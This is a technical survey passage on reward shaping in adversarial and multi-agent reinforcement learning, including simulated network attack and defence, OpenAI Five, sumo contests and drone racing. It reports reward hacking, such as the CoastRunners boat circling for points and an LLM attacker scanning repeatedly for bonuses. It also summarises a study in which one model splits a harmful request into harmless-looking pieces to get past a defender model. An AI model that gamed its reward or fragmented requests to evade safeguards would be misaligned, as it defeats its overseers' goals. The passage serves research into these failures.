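Here $o$ is what the attacker observes, $a$ is its action, $B_j$ and $P_k$ are the bonuses and penalties, and the $w$ terms are their weights. C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* lists nine kinds of bonus, including one for winning the episode, and eighteen kinds of penalty. Many of the penalties discourage repetition, such as capturing a machine the attacker already owns or stopping one that has already stopped. Another penalty is meant to improve the numerical representation that the attacker uses for its options, and it depends on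 distances in that representation. This penalty can only be part of the training reward because it is unrelated to whether an attack succeeds.

Using this many reward terms gives the designer close control, but each term adds a weight that can be set wrong. Goel and colleagues warn that an attacker can raise its reward by repeating low-value connections without advancing the attack, and that a plot of total reward may not show this. A penalty for repeating an action helps only if the simulator detects the repetition and the penalty is larger than the action's reward.

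All these rewards are for the attacker. CyberBattleSim has no built-in reward for a defender, so Kunz and colleagues derived one from the attacker's.

### The boat that did not finish

A well-known example of repeated rewards going wrong comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who describe the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had expected the score to reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

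DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That describes the effect fairly, but Clark and Amodei had used the game's own score as the reward, not added the points to speed up training. A reward that someone else designed for another purpose can therefore cause the same problem as a badly chosen bonus.

OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It did not report testing any of them on the boat. Rewarding each target only once, as Google Research Football does with its regions, would have left no reward in the lagoon after the first lap. The boat would then have had to hit targets elsewhere to gain more reward, but it would still have had no direct incentive to cross the finish line.

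### An attacker that scanned and stopped

In 2026, two Stanford students ran into several of these problems in one project and recorded what fixed them. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other on a network of four machines, using the open-weight language model Qwen3.5-9B for both. The agents typed real commands, and the attacker tried to reach two protected files on each machine: a user flag, which it could read after logging in, and a root flag, which required administrator rights.

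At first, the students gave the attacker a fairly large bonus for every valid command. The attacker responded by repeatedly scanning ports, which means checking which services a machine offers. Each scan was a valid command, so a long episode of scanning earned a positive return. After the students reduced the bonus and penalized repeated scans, the attacker moved on to stealing passwords.

The attacker then got stuck again. The students had included a one-time bonus for leaking login credentials, and the attacker learned to leak them and stop. Giving the bonus only once did not prevent this, probably because the next steps were hard and failed attacks carried a penalty. The students removed the bonus so that credentials were useful mainly for getting further into the network, and found this was necessary for the attacker to reach a root flag.

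The final reward kept some credit for partial progress. It assigned 0.5 to leaked credentials, 1.5 to running code on a target, 3.5 to a user flag and 8 to a root flag, and gave credit only when the attacker got further than before in the same episode. An attacker that had only leaked credentials therefore earned another 3 for its first user flag and another 4.5 for a root flag. Leaking credentials could earn at most one sixteenth of the total, because repeating it added nothing.

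A third mistake, in an early version, was to reward the attacker when automatic checks found that a vulnerability still existed. The vulnerabilities were there from the start, so the attacker could earn this reward without doing anything. The students reduced this reward and tied the attacker's reward to evidence that the attacker had exploited something or gained access.

When the students cut the bonuses so far that nearly all the rewards were negative, the model began to produce broken commands and text unrelated to the task. They therefore kept a small bonus for commands that ran properly, but set it low enough that a long series of harmless commands could not earn more than a real capture.

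With the final reward, the attacker stole credentials in 71% of episodes and captured a user flag in 21%, compared with 5% and 2% for the same model without training. The trained attacker also captured a root flag once. These figures come from a single training run, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works. The trained attacker's average reward was lower than the untrained model's, because it had replaced safe scans with attacks that often failed. The students judged it by how far its attacks got instead of by its average reward.

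## Adding progress rewards without changing the game

The Stanford students found their final reward by watching the attacker go wrong and revising it repeatedly. A designer can do part of that work on paper by checking two things about any extra reward in a two-player game. The new game should have the same equilibria as the old one, so that players who master it have also mastered the task. The two sides' rewards should also still add up to zero, so that the guarantees that come with a minimax value still apply.

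Changing the rewards of a zero-sum game can change its equilibria even if the game stays zero-sum. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) study such changes in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*. In a game with a single move, a designer can make any pair of strategies the only equilibrium while keeping the game zero-sum, provided that both players mix over the same number of actions. For example, rock-paper-scissors could become a game whose only equilibrium is for both players to always choose rock.

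### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the best-known answer to the first question in 1999, for a single learner. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces their result to a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for making progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

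The remedy is to give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and to make the extra reward the discounted change in that score:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent gains progress reward when it moves to a state with a higher score and loses reward when it moves to a state with a lower one. Without discounting, an agent that rides a bicycle in a full circle gets no net progress reward, because it returns to the score it started with.

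The proof is a short sum. Over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, the extra rewards contribute

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] \;=\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted when it leaves. If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent does not choose where it starts, so this term shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

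### The theorem for games

The terms cancel no matter which player caused each move, so the argument carries over to games. For any fixed defender policy, shaping shifts the attacker's return by the same constant whatever the attacker does, so the attacker's best responses stay the same. The same is true of the defender, even if the designer gives it a different potential. Since an equilibrium is a pair of mutual best responses, the set of equilibria does not change.

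Lu and colleagues prove this for general-sum Markov games with any number of players, each with its own potential, as long as every potential is zero in terminal states. Their proof compares the values of states instead of adding up rewards over whole episodes. Shaping changes player $i$'s equilibrium value in each state from $V_i(s)$ to $V_i(s) - \Phi_i(s)$ but leaves the differences between the values of actions unchanged. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko published a similar proof in 2011, while Lu and colleagues' article was under review.

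Lu and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose player 1 can go straight from a first state to a final one or take a detour through a third, and the other players' actions have no effect. If the extra rewards don't come from a potential, then for some choice of three states the detour collects a different total extra reward than the direct step. Let $\Delta$ be the detour's total minus the direct step's, and suppose it is positive. They set the task reward to $\Delta/2$ for the direct step and to zero for everything else. The direct step is then better by $\Delta/2$ in the original game, but adding the extra rewards makes the detour better by $\Delta/2$.

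Any extra reward that is not potential-based changes the equilibria of some game, but not necessarily the game the designer cares about. In the example with two routes, a bonus of 0.1 per checkpoint isn't potential-based, yet the direct route is still the attacker's best choice against a defender that monitors. The risk of changing the equilibria is a good reason to use a potential-based reward when the designer knows little about the game. It matters less when the designer can solve the game or test the trained agents on the task reward.

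La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove a version of this result for a game between two language models. The attacker spreads a harmful request over a fixed number of turns, in pieces that each look harmless. The task reward comes only after the last turn. The defender gets −1 if the whole conversation was harmful and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the opposite. The potential may depend on the entire conversation so far, so it can track which checkpoints the attacker has already reached. It must equal a constant $c_0$ before the first turn and a constant $c_N$ after the last. Without discounting, the extra rewards in every conversation then add up to $c_N - c_0$, so both players' best responses stay the same.

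La Malfa and colleagues add a one-turn counterexample. The defender either answers or refuses, and the payoff is 0 in both cases, so every defender strategy is an equilibrium strategy. With a bonus of 1 for answering, the only equilibrium strategy is to always answer. They claim only that using a potential is sufficient to preserve the equilibria. The reward they used to train their models does not meet the theorem's conditions.

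### The repayment at the end

These results all require the potential to finish at a fixed value. In the example with two routes, suppose the potential is 0.2 for every checkpoint reached, with no discounting. Before the final step, the attacker has collected 0.2 on the direct route and 0.6 on the side route. A plain checkpoint bonus lets the attacker keep these rewards, so its expected returns are 0.5 on the direct route, including 0.3 from successes, and 0.6 on the side route, which it therefore prefers. A potential drops to zero when the episode ends, which subtracts the 0.2 or 0.6. The expected returns are then 0.3 and 0, as in the task itself, and they would be the same if each checkpoint were worth 20.

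With discounting, the final potential should be zero, not just any constant. If it is 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent keeps a bonus worth 0.61 when the game ends at step 50 but only 0.37 at step 100, which gives it an incentive to end the game sooner. La Malfa and colleagues can allow any constant because their conversations have a fixed length and no discounting. The final potential should also be zero when an episode stops at a time limit. In 2017, Marek Grzes extended the single-agent proof to tasks with a final time step.

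*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule in Google Research Football. Its potential comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. At every step, CLIP compares a picture of the pitch with an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". Adding CLIP's output directly to the reward would be risky, because a team could collect it by holding an attractive formation all match without trying to score. Ma and colleagues set the potential to zero at the final step, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, whatever formation the team holds.

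Ma and colleagues also switch between several such potentials during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential can change over time without altering the equilibria, if the extra reward is $\gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$. The score added when the agent enters a state is then the same one subtracted when it leaves, even if the designer has revised the scores in between.

Some training programs routinely clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which can stop the final deduction from fully cancelling the progress rewards. Suppose the potential is 0.5 per checkpoint. On the side route, the attacker gains 1.5 over three separate steps and should lose 1.5 at the end, but clipping reduces the deduction to 1. The side route is now worth 0.5 and the direct route is still worth 0.3, so the attacker learns to take the side route, which never succeeds. Bahrpeyma lists reward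 normalisation, a related adjustment, among the places where theory and practice often diverge.

### How a reward that cancels can still help

If the extra rewards cancel over an episode, they can only help by changing how the agent learns. Adding them to the quantity $\delta_t$, from which Schulman and colleagues build their advantage estimate, gives

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,[V+\Phi](s_{t+1}) - [V+\Phi](s_t).$$

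Shaping therefore has the same effect on $\delta_t$ as adding $\Phi$ to the value network's estimates. A good potential makes the learner's early predictions of who will win more accurate. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping in Q-learning is likewise equivalent to choosing particular initial estimates of the action values.

The head start from progress rewards may not last. In the ten-choice attack, suppose the potential is 0.1 for each correct choice so far, a mistake ends the episode, the value network starts at zero everywhere, and there is no discounting. With $\lambda = 0$, a correct first choice has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has an advantage of 0, so the first batch pushes the attacker in the right direction. But nearly all attempts that start correctly fail later, and the mistake cancels the progress rewards they collected. The value network therefore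 learns to predict −0.1 after one correct choice, which reduces the advantage of that choice to 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If the attacker has still not completed an attack by then, it no longer has a signal favoring the correct first choice.

With $\lambda = 1$, the extra rewards give no signal even at the start, because in a failed attempt they add up to the same total whether the first choice was right or wrong. A plain checkpoint bonus keeps rewarding partial progress throughout training, which makes it more helpful for exploration than a potential but also lets it mislead the attacker.

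Lu and colleagues note that the ideal potential is each state's equilibrium value. With that potential, a player could choose well by looking only one step ahead. A designer who already knew those values would have little need for training, so in practice designers aim for a rough approximation. The target is still well defined in a two-player zero-sum game, because each state has a single minimax value.

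Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that shaping can also affect which equilibrium the learners reach, because it changes what they explore. Suppose the two people in battle of the sexes walk to their venues step by step. A potential that rises on the way to the opera could make the opera the more likely outcome, and the first player would then earn 2 instead of 1. The choice of equilibrium matters less in a two-player zero-sum game because all equilibria have the same value, although two equilibrium policies may differ in how heavily they beat a weak opponent.

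### Rewards that no longer cancel between the players

Potential-based rewards also do well on the second check. If the attacker's potential is $\Phi_A$ and the defender's is $\Phi_D$, the extra rewards change the sum of the two returns by $-\Phi_A(s_0) - \Phi_D(s_0)$, which neither player can influence. The zero-sum game becomes a constant-sum game, which has the same guarantees. If $\Phi_D = -\Phi_A$, the extra rewards also cancel each other at every step.

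Ordinary bonuses usually fail this check. Suppose each side earns $a$ for every point of damage it deals and loses $b$ for every point it takes. If the attacker deals $D_A$ points and the defender deals $D_D$, the two rewards add up to

$$(aD_A - bD_D) + (aD_D - bD_A) = (a-b)(D_A + D_D).$$

The two sides' rewards sum to zero only if $a = b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, an exchange in which each side deals 10 points of damage gives each side a reward of 5, so both can raise their returns by continuing to damage each other for as long as the game allows. If the values are swapped, each side loses 5 in the same exchange, so both have a reason to avoid each other.

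*Gym-μRTS* (2021), which presents a research platform for real-time strategy games, uses progress rewards that make the game non-zero-sum. A side earns 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. It also earns 4 for each combat unit it produces, 1 for each worker, each harvested resource and each valid attack, and 0.2 for each building. The opponent loses nothing when a side earns these smaller rewards. Two sides that each build three combat units and then draw earn at least 12 apiece, more than the 10 for a win. The paper acknowledges that agents can gain more from such behaviour than from winning.

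### Subtracting the opponent's reward

OpenAI used a simple remedy in Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five heroes. Its program, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists 21 rewards and penalties. A win is worth 5 to every hero on the team, and destroying a barracks is worth 6. A hero loses 1 when it dies and earns 0.006 for each unit of gold. Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6, which partly offsets the large reward the killer earns for the gold and experience that come with the kill.

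OpenAI then subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's own reward:

$$r_i' = r_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{enemies}} r_j.$$

Each hero's reward has the enemy team's average reward subtracted from it, so a team's total reward is its original total minus the enemy's. The other team gets the same number with the opposite sign, which makes the game zero-sum whatever the 21 reward weights are. For example, when a hero dies, it loses 1 and each of its five opponents gains 0.2.

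Two further adjustments leave the sum at zero. Heroes grow so much stronger during a match that the late game would otherwise dominate the reward, so OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the time in minutes. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth about 1.3 instead of 6. The second adjustment, which OpenAI called team spirit, replaces a hero's reward $\rho_i$ with $(1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the team's average and $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. This moves reward between teammates without changing their total.

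OpenAI Five's reward passes the second check but not the first. OpenAI modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, but says that the guarantees "do not apply here". Heroes keep their reward for gold after they spend or lose it. The time factor also stops later losses from exactly cancelling earlier gains. A hero that gains a reward of 1 at minute 10 and loses it at minute 30 keeps 0.6 − 0.22 = 0.38. OpenAI Five therefore trained on a zero-sum game that differed slightly from Dota 2.

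This difference can matter, as in the example of the attacker with two routes. If the defender loses 0.2 whenever the attacker earns 0.2 for a checkpoint, the checkpoint rewards sum to zero, but the attacker still prefers the side route against a defender that monitors.

### The opposed part and the common part

Subtraction has a general form that works for any two rewards. Write $r_A$ and $r_D$ for the attacker's and the defender's rewards, and let

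$$z = \frac{r_A - r_D}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{r_A + r_D}{2}.$$

The attacker's and defender's rewards can be written as $r_A = c + z$ and $r_D = c - z$. The *opposed part*, $z$, is what one side gains at the other's expense, and the *common part*, $c$, is what both gain or lose together. Subtracting the opponent's reward from each side's own leaves $2z$ for the attacker and $-2z$ for the defender, so the common part cancels.

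In the damage example, the opposed part is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)(D_A - D_D)$ and the common part is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)(D_A + D_D)$. After subtraction, only the sum $a + b$ matters, so the designer no longer has to balance the two weights. The factor of 2 is harmless if it applies to the whole reward. But if the designer subtracts only the progress rewards, they count double relative to the task reward unless the designer halves them.

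A common part may also be deliberate. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated four-legged and human-like bodies to compete in simple physical games. In their sumo game, the winner gets 1,000 and the loser −1,000, but both get −1,000 for a draw. In another game, a blocker has to stop a runner from reaching a goal. If the blocker succeeds, the runner gets −1,000, and the blocker gets 1,000 if it is still standing at the end or 0 if it has fallen over.

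| Event | First side's reward | Second side's reward | Opposed part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two football teams draw 0–0 after each collects all ten checkpoint rewards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each side deals 10 points of damage, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Two sumo wrestlers draw | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| A blocker stops the runner but falls over | 0 | −1,000 | 500 | −500 |
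| The defender shuts the network down, at a cost of 0.5 to its owner | 0 (attacker) | −0.5 (defender) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first two rows, the common part is an unintended side effect of the bonus, and subtraction removes it. In the sumo game, subtraction would give both wrestlers 0 for a draw, which removes the penalty meant to discourage stalling. In the last row, it would give the attacker 0.5 whenever the defender shut the network down, even though the attacker in the example cares only about getting in. Subtraction is therefore safer for progress rewards than for the task reward.

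### Fading the extra reward out

Bansal and colleagues wanted their agents to learn from the result of each contest, but an untrained body can't even stand up, so it almost never wins by luck. They added rewards for basic movement and phased them out during training. At step $t$ of a contest that ends at step $T$, the agent's reward is

$$r_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\, R\,[t = T],$$

where $s_t$ is the movement reward and $R$ is the result, which counts only at the last step. The weight $\alpha$ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 rounds in a penalty shootout game. This takes up about 10–15% of a typical run.

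The movement rewards fail both checks. For example, both sumo wrestlers earn a bonus for staying upright, so the game is general-sum while $\alpha$ is above zero. Once $\alpha$ reaches zero, only the competition reward remains, so only its equilibria matter for the rest of training.

To test whether fading mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of the two rewards throughout, and played them against agents whose movement rewards had faded. They averaged the results over 800 games at several points in training. The agents with faded rewards won by a clear margin in both sumo and the shootout. Without fading, the sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring. In the shootout, the goalkeeper learned to stay on its feet but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

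A human-like wrestler earned 5 for each step it stayed upright. With a discount factor of 0.995, staying upright forever would be worth $5/(1-0.995) = 1{,}000$, as much as winning at once. A time limit and the penalty for a draw lower that figure, but a wrestler could still earn a lot by standing still. Bansal and colleagues also found that the agents could not learn without any movement reward, so fading it out was only part of the reason they succeeded.

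Fading removes the distortion only at the end, and the agent may have learned bad habits by then. Suppose the attacker with two routes starts with 0.2 per checkpoint, and its training reward fades in the same way. Against a defender that monitors, the direct route earns $0.2\alpha + 0.3(1-\alpha)$ and the side route earns $0.6\alpha$. The direct route earns more once $\alpha$ falls below 3/7 (about 0.43). In a 500-round schedule, this happens around round 286, so training favours the wrong route for more than half the schedule. If the attacker then takes the direct route only once in 1,000 episodes, it sees a success about once in 3,333 episodes. It can still recover, but only if it explores enough.

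If the movement reward instead fades too quickly, the agent loses it before it has learned enough to win. Later work has kept the same basic approach. *CompetEvo* (2024), which trains fighting robots whose body shapes also evolve, uses the same linear mixture and switches to rewarding only results after a preset number of generations.

### Learning the extra reward from results

A designer still has to define a measure of progress for a potential or a fading schedule. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) train a neural network to produce one. Their method alternates between training the agents on the network's current rewards and updating the network using short, stored segments of the agents' experience. Each update adjusts the network so that the segment with the higher original reward in each pair also gets the higher total learned reward. The learned reward can give feedback at every step,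 even if the original reward arrives only occasionally.

ARMS replaces the original reward instead of adding to it, so the theorems about potentials don't apply. Abboud and Gal instead prove that an agent has the same best responses under both rewards if, with all other agents' policies fixed, the new reward ranks every possible course of events in the same order as the old one. If this holds for every agent, the original and modified games have the same equilibria.

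The result requires a deterministic environment, because matching the order of outcomes is not enough when outcomes are random. Suppose an attacker can choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.2 and a 30% chance of a reward of 1. The gamble is better, with an expected reward of 0.3. Raising the 0.2 to 0.9 keeps the outcomes in the same order but makes the guaranteed option better.

An opponent that randomises causes the same difficulty, and many zero-sum equilibria require randomness. Suppose the defender can guard one of two servers, and the attacker earns 2 for reaching the first or 1 for reaching the second, but only if that server is unguarded. In equilibrium, the defender guards the first server two thirds of the time, which makes both targets equally attractive. If a learned reward changes the 2 to a 10, the outcomes keep the same order, but the defender now guards the first server ten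 elevenths of the time. The proof assumes that an agent's opponents behave predictably, so it does not apply to an equilibrium like this one. The rewards from two networks trained separately for an attacker and a defender also would not generally sum to zero.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on cooperating agents, not opponents. Each agent had to reach a series of goals on a grid without blocking the others. An agent earned 0.01 for each waypoint on its planned path and received the accumulated reward every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms they tried, ARMS ended training with a total of about 2,156 on the original reward, compared with 1,307 for a potential based on distance to the goal and 1,213 without shaping.

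Yet the ARMS agents had hardly reached any goals. They had learned to step back and forth over the same waypoint, which earned the small reward half the time. In tests, the 16 agents together reached about one goal every two 256-step episodes. Abboud and Gal then raised the setting that encourages exploration from 0.023 to 0.35, and the average rose to about eight goals per episode, with wide variation between runs. Even a learned reward that ranked everything perfectly would not have prevented the oscillation, because the original reward already rewarded it.

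## Experiments that compare final-result and progress rewards

An agent's return doesn't reliably show which of two rewards works better, because each reward has its own scale. For example, in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained some defenders of a simulated computer network with a penalty that applied only when the attacker held every machine. In one set-up, these defenders had an average return of 0.0, the highest possible, even though the attacker held about nine machines.

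A fair comparison needs a measure that doesn't depend on the training reward. In a game, researchers can let the trained agents play each other and count wins. They often convert the results to Elo ratings, a chess system in which a lead of 150 points corresponds to an expected score of about 70%. In network defence, Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines. Either measure can still favour one kind of agent, because an Elo rating depends on which other agents are in the pool and a plain count gives an office laptop the same weight as a critical server.

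### Generals.io with and without shaping

The earlier Generals.io agent used potential-based shaping because games were long and computing power was limited. According to *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, it first learned to imitate strong human players and then trained by self-play, for 36 hours on one GPU. Its potential compared the two players' land, armies and castles:

$$\Phi = 0.3\,\phi_{\text{land}} + 0.3\,\phi_{\text{army}} + 0.4\,\phi_{\text{castle}}, \qquad \phi_x = \frac{\log(x_{\text{own}}/x_{\text{enemy}})}{\log(\text{max ratio})}.$$

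Swapping the players reverses the sign of $\Phi$, so with full information the shaping keeps the game zero-sum.

The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against an agent trained by self-play on wins and losses alone. The unshaped agent attacked too readily, while the shaped agent built a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. Shaping with a potential that ends at zero doesn't change which strategies are best, so the unshaped agent's aggression probably reflected incomplete training rather than a flaw in the win-or-loss reward.

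The 2026 agent's results support that reading. Straka and colleagues removed the shaping, the human games and the pool of past opponents, and trained on four GPUs for seven days. Over two months on the public ladder, their agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent and lost the other to a connection failure. But the new agent had a different network and far more training, so these results show only that rewarding just the final outcome can be enough.

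Straka and colleagues trained eight agents that differed only in reward and random seed. Four received a reward only for the final result, and the other four also received a potential-based reward for land and army size. Each agent trained on one GPU, using boards of 18 by 18 cells instead of up to 23 by 23. The researchers then rated saved versions of all eight by playing them against each other.

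The shaped agents were slightly behind on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training, but they led in every pair with matching seeds from round 2,500 to round 6,000. After 24 hours, or about 5,000 rounds, they were ahead by about 150 Elo and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours, their average lead had fallen to about 90 Elo, and they won 65% of games. Two of the four pairs were level at that point, while in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 Elo.

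Straka and colleagues suggest that the lead would shrink further with more training. They trained their final agent on roughly ten times as many game turns as the agents in this test, but did not train a shaped agent for that long. Shaping might have made the final agent stronger, helped it reach the same level sooner, or made no difference.

A similar pattern appears in robot training without an opponent. *AtomicRL* (2026), which trains robots on long manipulation tasks, reports that dense rewards speed up early learning when success is rare but help less as the robot improves. It therefore gradually reduces these rewards during training, as Bansal and colleagues did in their physical contests.

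### Drones that race for gates

A drone-racing experiment provides stronger evidence for sparse rewards, although the drones receive their sparse reward at every gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained small quadcopters in simulation with two kinds of reward, each with and without an opponent.

| | Trained alone | Trained against another learner |
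|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | Progress towards the next gate | Progress towards the next gate, plus a reward for gaining on the opponent |
| Sparse reward | Rewards for passing gates and completing laps | The same rewards, which now depend on who is ahead |

The dense reward for progress at each step is $d_{t-1} - d_t$, where $d_t$ is the drone's distance from the next gate. The sparse reward is 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap in the lead. Each drone also receives a small penalty for sharp rotations and a penalty of 2 for a crash that ends its race.

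This is a checkpoint reward with a bonus for being ahead. On a track with six gates, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 110 before penalties, and one that trails earns 30. The trailing drone still earns reward for completing the lap, so the game is general-sum. The experiment compares frequent rewards that guide how the drone flies with occasional rewards for getting round the track first, but it doesn't test a reward for the final result alone.

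Pasumarti and colleagues used two tracks, each with and without obstacles, and ran 50 simulated races for each pairing on each layout. The drone trained against an opponent with the sparse reward won 91.17% of its races on average. Without obstacles, it won every race on one track and 84% on the other against the drone trained alone on dense rewards.

The drone trained with sparse rewards and an opponent had its weakest results on the simpler figure-of-eight track without obstacles. There it won 62% of races against the drone trained alone on sparse rewards and 66% against the drone trained with dense rewards and an opponent. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to opponents that flew into it or behaved in ways it had not met in training. A race in which both drones crash counts as a draw, so the races it did not win were not all defeats.

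The drone trained alone on dense rewards completed 100% and 98% of its runs on the two clear tracks, but none once there were obstacles. To get around the obstacles, a drone has to fly away from the next gate before reaching it, and the progress reward penalises that immediately. Without discounting, the drone would regain the loss on its way back, so the detour should not reduce its total progress reward. The drone probably failed because, while still untrained, it met the penalty before it discovered the way round.

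The sparse reward was not enough without an opponent either. When trained alone, the sparse-reward drone completed 98% of its runs on the figure-of-eight track with obstacles but none on the harder obstacle track. It was also slower than the dense-reward drone on clear tracks, taking 5.29 seconds per lap instead of 4.76 on the figure-of-eight. Adding an opponent let the sparse-reward drone handle both obstacle tracks, but often led to more defeats for the dense-reward drone. The 91% win rate therefore reflects the combination of sparse rewards and competition.

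The policies then flew real 32-gram drones without further training. The policy trained with sparse rewards and competition flew at an average speed within 0.43 metres per second of its simulated speed, compared with 0.76 for the policy trained alone on dense rewards. It also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the figure-of-eight with obstacles.

Each real-world match-up consisted of only three races. On the clear figure-of-eight, the competitive sparse-reward drone did better against the drone trained alone on dense rewards, but the two tied on overall win rate. This was because the sparse-reward drone drew all three races against the other competitive drone, which flew badly and lost to every other opponent. In those races, the sparse-reward drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start. On the harder track, it won two races against the drone trained alone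 on dense rewards and drew one.

### Defending a network against a fixed attacker

Bates and colleagues compared five rewards for a defender, with 25 training runs for each reward and configuration. Their main simulator, Yawning Titan, represented the network as a chain of 2 to 50 machines with one entry point. Each episode lasted 100 steps. The attacker did nothing on 10% of steps. On the rest, it tried to take another machine and always succeeded unless the defender stopped it. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or, in the main experiments, place a decoy.

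The simulator normally calculates the reward at the end of a step. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. Bates and colleagues therefore scored each step by the largest number of machines the attacker held at any point during it. They ran each trained defender for 1,000 episodes and averaged the scores over all network sizes and orders of play.

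| Name | Reward at each step | Average compromised machines |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | +1 if the attacker holds no machines, −1 if it holds all of them | 2.00 |
| Clean-network reward | +1 if the attacker holds no machines | 2.69 |
| Per-machine penalty with action costs | −1 for each compromised machine, and a cost for most defensive actions | 6.21 |
| Per-machine penalty | −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 |
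| Total-loss penalty | −1 if the attacker holds all the machines | 10.29 |

The total-loss penalty did worst because it stops giving feedback long before the defence is good. Under this reward, a defender that saves one machine out of 50 scores the same as one that saves all 50. Once the defender can reliably save one, every episode has the same return, so training has no signal for improving the policy. The clean-network reward keeps giving feedback because a better defence earns it more often.

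The poor result for the per-machine penalty is more surprising, since it is nearly the same as the measure Bates and colleagues used for scoring. A perfect learner should do well with it, so the problem probably lies in the training. In the 50-machine network, with decoys available and the attacker moving first, all 25 runs with the clean-network reward and all 25 with the combined reward reached the best possible score of 0.90, while none of the 50 runs with dense rewards did.

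The size of the rewards may be part of the explanation. The per-machine penalty is 50 per step when 50 machines are lost, while the clean-network reward never exceeds 1. Bates and colleagues found that adding a constant to the clean-network reward could ruin training. Their version of PPO put a single limit on the combined updates to the policy and the value network, so large errors in the value estimates left little of that limit for policy updates. Giving the two networks separate limits, with some further tuning, largely solved the problem. They report this fix for the clean-network reward and its shifted versions, but it might also have helped the dense rewards.

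That detail of PPO can't fully explain the results, because the clean-network and combined rewards also did best with DQN, an algorithm that learns action values. Whether the dense reward is positive or negative also seems to matter little, since in a ten-machine network, a reward of +1 for each safe machine gave results similar to the per-machine penalty.

The clean-network reward is also unusually easy to earn because every episode starts with a clean network, and the defender only has to keep it clean or restore it. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why sparse rewards worked, and they do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general. An attacker, by contrast, may need a long series of correct choices before it earns its first reward.

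In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) trained some defenders that moved before the attacker and had no decoys. The attacker therefore moved last in each step, so the network could end a step clean only if the attacker did nothing, which it did 10% of the time. On networks of 10 machines, defenders trained with the clean-network reward left an average of 3.91 compromised, while those trained with the per-machine penalty left 1.76. With 50 machines, the averages were 12.68 and 8.30.

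When the defender could place decoys, it could block an attack in advance and earn the sparse clean-network reward on every step. The averages for that reward fell to 0 with 10 machines and 1.36 with 50, compared with 1.48 and 8.42 for the dense per-machine penalty. The sparse reward had done worse than the dense one without decoys, but it did much better when the defender could earn it more often. The learning algorithm also mattered. With the modified PPO and further tuning, all 25 runs on the 10-machine network reached the best possible score even without decoys.

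The attacker in these experiments never learned, so each defender faced the single-agent problem of finding a best response to one fixed pattern of attack. Even the order of moves made a big difference, and a learning attacker could change much more than its timing. When the attacker always moved first, the average was 0.90 machines for the combined reward and 4.13 for the per-machine penalty. When Bates and colleagues randomised who moved first in each episode, and alternated the order from then on, the averages rose to 4.50 and 11.75.

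### When one server matters most

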